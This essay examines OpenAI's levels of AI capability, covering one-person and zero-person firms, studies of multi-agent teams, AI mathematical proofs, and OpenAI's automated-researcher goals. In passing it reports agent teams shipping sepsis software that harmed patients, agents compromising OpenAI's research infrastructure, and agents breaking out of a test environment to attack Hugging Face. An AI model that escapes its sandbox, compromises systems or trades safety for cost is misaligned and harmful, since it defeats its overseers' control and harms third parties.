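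### Firms with few people and firms with none

Altman made a broader claim in September 2026, days after the release of GPT-6 Astra. In Axios' *Altman sees revenge of "idea guy"*, he says that with the new model "you can start and run a small business effectively", as if you had expert employees in every field. His best example was a man who built a piece of software with AI and sold it to 50 people for about $500 a month each, or about $25,000 a month in total, a good income for one person. But the man used the older GPT-5.6, and Altman credits the AI with writing the software, not with finding the customers or running the business. The example that involved Astra was a computer game that might appeal to a few thousand people.

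Six months earlier, Altman had described entrepreneurs in India attempting "zero person" startups, with AI writing the software, doing the legal work and answering customers. *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the remark but names no company and gives no results. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* notes the lack of evidence on how many such businesses survive a year, what they earn and whether customers keep paying. US business applications reached a record of more than three million in the first half of 2026, but that boom began during the COVID pandemic, before chatbots were useful.

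A firm with no employees makes very different demands on AI from a firm with one. If a firm goes from ten employees to one, it saves nine salaries and still has someone to notice errors such as an invented bank account. Removing the last employee saves only one more salary and leaves the AI to catch its own mistakes. Altman's software seller is evidence for the reduction to one employee. To replace that last person, an AI would have to keep the business going without anyone to prompt it, approve its purchases or deal with its worst decisions. Project Vend, Andon Market and NEC's division all kept people for at least some of that work.

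A "zero person" startup still begins with someone who decides to found it. That founder counts as one of its workers if they spend their days writing prompts, but is more like a shareholder if they only collect the profits.

### Why competent agents can make a poor team

Two studies from late 2026 found that adding agents to catch the mistakes one agent misses in its own work, as human organizations do with people, often fails. This is because agents that do well alone can neglect problems that aren't clearly any one agent's job.

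*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, using five Claude models. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, a project manager split the job into eight parts for eight programmers. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the budget allowed treatment for only 14.

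The teams usually gave more weight to the budget. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software caught roughly 17 fewer of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's, a gap of about 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only one to five for two less capable models. More capable models didn't always have larger gaps. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

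Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, and less likely to fix it when they found that it would harm patients. Across the models, single agents' software caught 24 points more of the sepsis cases than teams' software did. Statistically adjusting for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it reduced the difference to 4 points. This explanation fit the news task less well.

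Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole program and free to change any part of it. This brought the sepsis teams back to the single agents' level. The study is limited as evidence about competence because the goals conflicted, and the teams' less safe programs were also cheaper. The teams made a different trade-off, which is worrying in a hospital but doesn't show that they were unable to do the job.

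*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different people and share a scarce resource. It compared a team with one agent per user to a single coordinator serving everyone, in 77 scenarios with up to five models from three developers. The results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings, as a share of the best possible outcome, were as follows.

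| Shared resource | Coordinator | Team that can communicate | Team with the best remedy tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget for researchers' jobs | 64% | 30% | Above the coordinator with 4 or 8 users, after adding a lead that ranks jobs by value |
| A queue for software changes before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 97%, with a lead and a stated order of priority |
| A full clinic calendar with urgent patients | 84% | 71% | 95%, with stricter booking instructions |

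In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and the coordinator honored a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. Messages often arrived in time but didn't reach the agent's working context before it placed the order. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with and without a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% succeeded with the rule and 46% without it.

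Larger teams also had many idle agents. As the group sharing a computing budget grew from four to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Communication could also make results worse. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents that could read shared patient notes but not message each other did better than those that could do both, by 81% to 70%.

These teams resemble clients competing for a service more than employees of one firm, since their users had different goals. But departments within a firm also compete for budgets, and the usual management remedies are a person in charge, a list of priorities and a rule about reading messages first.

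Another weakness is that copies of one model lack the differences human colleagues bring to a group, so they tend to make the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between services that could complete eight requests in total. Groups from five models left capacity unused after sharing the same evidence. In two of the models, results differed markedly depending on whether each agent received a different random number or the whole group received the same one, even though the agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate.

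### What small trials cannot show about large organizations

The largest team in *Worse Together* had 52 agents, and NEC's division has about 80, far fewer than OpenAI's 4,500 employees. A group of nine has 36 possible pairs of colleagues, while a group of 4,500 has more than 10 million. Large companies use departments and managers so that most pairs never need to talk. None of these trials tested whether AI could run many departments whose decisions affect one another.

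Short trials also often miss rare disasters. Suppose an AI manager makes a ruinous mistake once every two years on average, with the same chance each week. A six-month trial would have about a 78% chance of ending without one, and the manager would appear reliable. A simulation can cover more time, but it includes only the lawsuits, frauds and supplier failures that its designers thought of.

The small trials may also make AI look worse than it would in a large company. Anthropic's employees and the Journal's reporters were trying to trick the shopkeeper, which most customers don't do. Established companies also have records, written procedures, lawyers and a reputation. NEC's agents could start by analyzing the company's existing data under its existing rules, whereas Luna had to find customers for a shop nobody had heard of.

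## From Innovators to Organizations at OpenAI, late 2024 to December 2026

OpenAI put Level 4, "Innovators", directly below Level 5, which implies that AI will learn to invent before it can do the work of an organization. By the end of 2026 OpenAI's models had made major discoveries in mathematics, while people still ran its research laboratory with extensive help from agents. Progress at OpenAI had so far followed the order of the scale, but whether invention has to come first depends on what the organization does.

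### Two standards for Level 4

OpenAI describes Level 4 as AI that can "aid in invention", which is a much lower standard than Bloomberg's description, AI that comes up with innovations. An AI that runs an engineer's calculations overnight meets OpenAI's standard even if every idea comes from the engineer, but to meet Bloomberg's, the AI has to supply the idea.

AI probably met the lower standard within months of the scale's appearance. In the fall of 2024, at a hackathon for OpenAI's o1 model, a design software startup built a system that repeatedly revised an airfoil, the cross-section of a wing. The first version would not have flown, but the final one had competitive lift. In a November 2024 interview for *How To Build The Future*, Garry Tan, the head of the startup investor Y Combinator, told Altman that this sounded like Level 4. That fits if Level 4 means helping an engineer, but an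 airfoil that competes with existing ones is good design work and not clearly an innovation.

### The proofs of October 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed the proof that month in *The Mathocalypse*. Subhash Khot proposed the conjecture in 2002. It concerns puzzles in which each rule links two variables, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. The conjecture states that it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from puzzles in which hardly any can. This means that no fast method exists unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

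The proof settles how well computers can approximate many practical problems. One is splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. An algorithm from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible number of links, and the proof implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

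OpenAI also proved that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory. Later in October it published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. These results meet Bloomberg's standard for Level 4 in mathematics, because the AI supplied ideas that specialists had spent years looking for.

The proofs are weaker evidence about other fields. OpenAI released them in a form that a computer can check line by line, whereas a biologist may need years of trials to learn whether an AI's idea for a drug works. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

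Mathematicians had also written exact statements of these conjectures before the AI started. Altman set a broader standard in the YC interview, where he compared a Level 4 system to a scientist who explores a poorly understood phenomenon for a long time and works out what is happening. For example, a doctor who notices that patients on a heart drug are sleeping better must decide what to ask before there is any conjecture to prove.

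### Whether invention has to come first

Most of the new problems an organization meets, such as a supplier's bankruptcy, a change in the law or a competitor halving its prices, are new only to that organization. A bakery that loses its flour supplier can do what other bakeries did. A payroll bureau can go for decades without needing an idea that nobody has had before, like the one the Unique Games Conjecture required. This weakens one argument for placing Organizations above Innovators on the scale, which is that every organization meets new problems, so an AI that could only repeat known solutions would eventually get stuck.

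Another argument is that an organization must coordinate as well as invent. A vaccine company must find a vaccine, then test it, manufacture it and keep it cold on the way to the clinic. An AI that did all this would need an Innovator's abilities and the ability to coordinate many jobs. The argument is convincing for a vaccine company, but it doesn't show that coordination requires invention, since an airline can coordinate thousands of flights with methods that are decades old.

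Skill at invention may not carry over to management either. A conjecture stays the same while someone works on it, but a manager's problems change every week. A proof checker can also definitively show whether a proof is correct, while a manager may never learn whether a different price would have been better. OpenAI's agents were uneven even within technical work. In the same fall as the proofs, they failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model), according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

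Altman has expected the two abilities to develop separately. In the October 2025 interview on Conversations with Tyler, he said he thought there was a chance that GPT-6 would really be able to do new science. When the economist Tyler Cowen asked about the intangible knowledge needed to do business in the Gulf states, Altman replied that he didn't think GPT-6 would have it and that he would still bring in human experts.

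Coordination might not be a separate step. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, had expected people to have to design teams of agents as carefully as they design companies. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) says he was wrong and calls organizing work "just one more thing AI can learn to do". The failures of agent teams in the November 2026 studies suggest that AI still had much to learn. But if general improvements in AI also make it better at management, Levels 4 and 5 could arrive close together, in either order.

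| Organization | What its work requires | Must AI be able to invent first? |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll bureau | Applying known rules accurately and on time | No |
| Airline | Coordinating crews, aircraft and bookings by established methods | No |
| Car manufacturer | New designs every few years, plus production and sales | Yes, if the design department counts |
| Vaccine company | Discovery, trials, manufacturing and delivery | Yes |
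| Research laboratory | New results | Yes |

The order holds for organizations that sell new knowledge or new designs, and for large companies if "an entire organization" includes their research departments, but not for the many organizations that do familiar work well. Under the lower standard for Level 4, the order has already held chronologically, because AI was aiding invention in 2024, before it could run a shop, but this doesn't show that running a shop depends on invention.

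### Altman's explanation of the levels, November 2024

Altman told Tan that OpenAI drew up the levels because people used "AGI" to mean many different things. He called the list a best guess at "roughly" the order of events. Such a forecast can be right even if no level depends on the one below it, so the objection that the levels are separate applications of AI is weaker against a forecast than against a scale of ability.

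Altman called Level 5 "slightly amorphous" and then described it as doing "that", meaning a scientist's work at Level 4, at the scale of a whole company or organization. Taken literally, this makes invention part of Level 5, so an AI couldn't reach Level 5 before Level 4. It also excludes the payroll bureau and the airline, which don't invent, although the published phrase covers them. Altman was speaking casually and may have meant only that Level 5 is larger in scale.

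In Altman's account, coordination also starts earlier than the names of the levels suggest. Agents at Level 3 would already work together and ask people for help when needed. Tan saw the same pattern below Level 3 and called the levels "fractal", since several agents that correct one another resemble a very small organization. If that is right, Level 3 and Level 5 differ partly in size.

Altman had once expected the jump from Level 3 to Level 4 to be much harder than the one before it and to require at least medium-sized new ideas. But the airfoil and a few other demonstrations convinced him that people could get a great deal of innovation out of existing models by using them creatively. He gave no similar estimate for the jump from Level 4 to Level 5.

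### An AI chief executive, October 2025

A year later, Altman told Cowen that OpenAI should be the first big company with an AI chief executive, which fits the description of Level 5, though he didn't use that name. Cowen assumed that he meant AI would run parts of the company, such as the finance department, but Altman said he meant the whole company. He treated the idea as a thought experiment, asking what would have to happen for an AI to run OpenAI much better than he does, and used the answers to think about how to design the company.

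Cowen also asked how long it would take for AI to run 85% of one significant division of OpenAI. Altman answered "some small single-digit number of years". Neither said what the 85% would measure. If it means working hours, and people keep the other 15%, the same staff could run a division about 6.7 times as large. If it means decisions, its significance depends on which ones people keep, because approving an annual budget can matter more than approving a thousand purchase orders.

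Cowen pointed out that the public role of chief executives was becoming more important, and Altman suggested that in this scenario he could remain the public face while the AI made the decisions. The AI would have more authority than any agent in the trials of shops and offices, but a person would still have to defend its choices to employees, investors and governments.

### The automated researcher, 2026

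A research laboratory's work is invention, so an AI that did all of it would have to be both an Innovator (Level 4) and an Organization (Level 5). A system that carried out a single project well would fit Level 4. To do the work of a whole laboratory, it would also have to choose among hundreds of projects, share out computing power and combine the results into one model.

In the fall of 2025, OpenAI set goals of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and an automated researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, describes the automated researcher as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. The intern only has to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

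Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), worded the 2028 goal more cautiously in *Built for broad benefit*, a plan published on June 8. They wrote that AI systems "may" by then do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research "in tandem" with its staff. They also rejected automating everything and gave people the long-term role of deciding what is worth doing. This is hard to reconcile with an AI chief executive for the whole company, unless that executive only carries out goals that people have set.

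In *Research acceleration*, a report from September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the intern goal by its own measurements. It also reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor in its research organization. OpenAI calculated agent-workdays by adding up how long its agents ran and dividing the total by eight hours. At that ratio, if ten researchers work eight hours each, their agents run for a total of 248 hours.

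By that count, agents supplied about 76% of the combined hours in mid-August. Their total had been below the human total before June, so the ratio more than tripled in less than three months. But the measure only counts time, so an agent that runs all night on an idea that fails adds as much as one that finds a real improvement. Kahn reported the figure as more than three days of "research output" for every human day, which is a much stronger claim. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) rightly objects that the figure doesn't mean research goes three times as fast.

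Faster agents speed up only the parts of research that they do. Suppose people spend 60 days of a 100-day project writing code and running experiments, and the other 40 choosing ideas, judging results and waiting for computing power. If agents do the first part ten times as fast, the project still takes 46 days, a little less than half the original time. OpenAI similarly wrote that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks.

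Success rates are better evidence of ability than running time. OpenAI found that success rates generally rose between January and July, although more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. In November it published a follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents were then finishing 46% of the research tasks delegated to them that take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen adds that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs. These results are impressive for systems that can run in parallel all night, but an employee who failed at more than half of their half-day tasks would not be ready to run a laboratory.

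### What people at OpenAI still do

OpenAI wrote in September that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The agents' output is consistent with this. When OpenAI sorted that output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating findings, high-level planning made up a minimal part. This probably understates how much agents contribute to planning, because OpenAI measured output in tokens, the small pieces of text that models produce, and a plan takes far fewer tokens than the code that carries it out.

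The company's decisions that summer illustrate this authority. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On August 7, it confined GPT-6 Astra to more secure systems after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the training work OpenAI analyzed, the computing power for Astra-class models fell by a further 59% in the following week. Researchers moved most of that computing power to other models, so the total hardly changed.

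To decide how long to pause, OpenAI had to weigh a delayed product against the chance of another incident, which no theorem could settle. The people who made the decision could lose their jobs or end up in court if they were wrong. Likewise, when agents broke out of a test environment that summer and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI had to account for the attack.

These human roles are only limited evidence of what AI can do. OpenAI may reserve such decisions for people because AI would make them badly, or because it wants people in charge regardless, as the June plan states. If Level 5 measures ability, an AI that could make every decision well would reach it even if OpenAI never gave it the authority to do so.

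### "The future of the firm" and the pace of organizational change

"The future of the firm" considers how companies might change before AI can run them. Asirvatham and Mokski published the essay on OpenAI's website on October 28, 2026, as part of *Intelligence Age*, OpenAI's series for independent voices. The views are their own, and their evidence comes entirely from existing economic research.

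They describe three ways for AI to enter a company. In the first, every employee gets a staff of AI agents and becomes a manager. A fictional accountant named Jace stops working on spreadsheets and does work closer to his former boss's. In the second, AI teams work beside human teams under the same managers. In the third, AI sits between executives and workers, gathering information for the executives and making the company's decisions more centralized.

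The first version eventually comes close to a small Level 5. Asirvatham and Mokski expect each employee's agents to include managers, accountants and lawyers, with the employee acting as a board of directors. They argue that this need not cause layoffs, because if AI can do 90% of a job, the person can take on goals ten times as large. But this requires that people still add something of value and that customers want ten times as much. The second condition is hard for a bookkeeping firm to meet, because its clients need only one set of accounts a year.

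Their most important argument for Level 5 is that AI with a broader range of abilities is harder to build but easier for a company to adopt. Staff have to learn a narrow tool and rearrange their work around it, but an AI that can do a whole team's job can learn the company's habits as a new employee does, so an executive can bring it in directly. Companies would therefore resist AI less as it approached Level 5.

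Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, by contrast, argue that how quickly AI has its effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. They still call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. On their view, a system could be able to do an organization's work for years before many organizations let it.

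Altman agreed with part of this in his conversation with Cowen. He expected AI to be good at most decisions fairly soon, but thought society and employees might take much longer to become comfortable with it. He said people trust other people more than AI, "even if they shouldn't", and may want a human doctor when the AI doctor is better. Even if a broad AI learns the hospital's habits, the patient still has to accept it.

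OpenAI's experience supports both sides. In October 2025, Altman believed AI agents could handle most of the messages his staff exchanged on Slack, a workplace chat service. But he said OpenAI was "very far" from having such a system, because nobody had tried to build it and people get stuck in their ways. Coding agents spread much faster. At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used them only modestly, but by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day. A researcher can start using a coding agent on their own, whereas replacing a chat service requires everyone to change at once.
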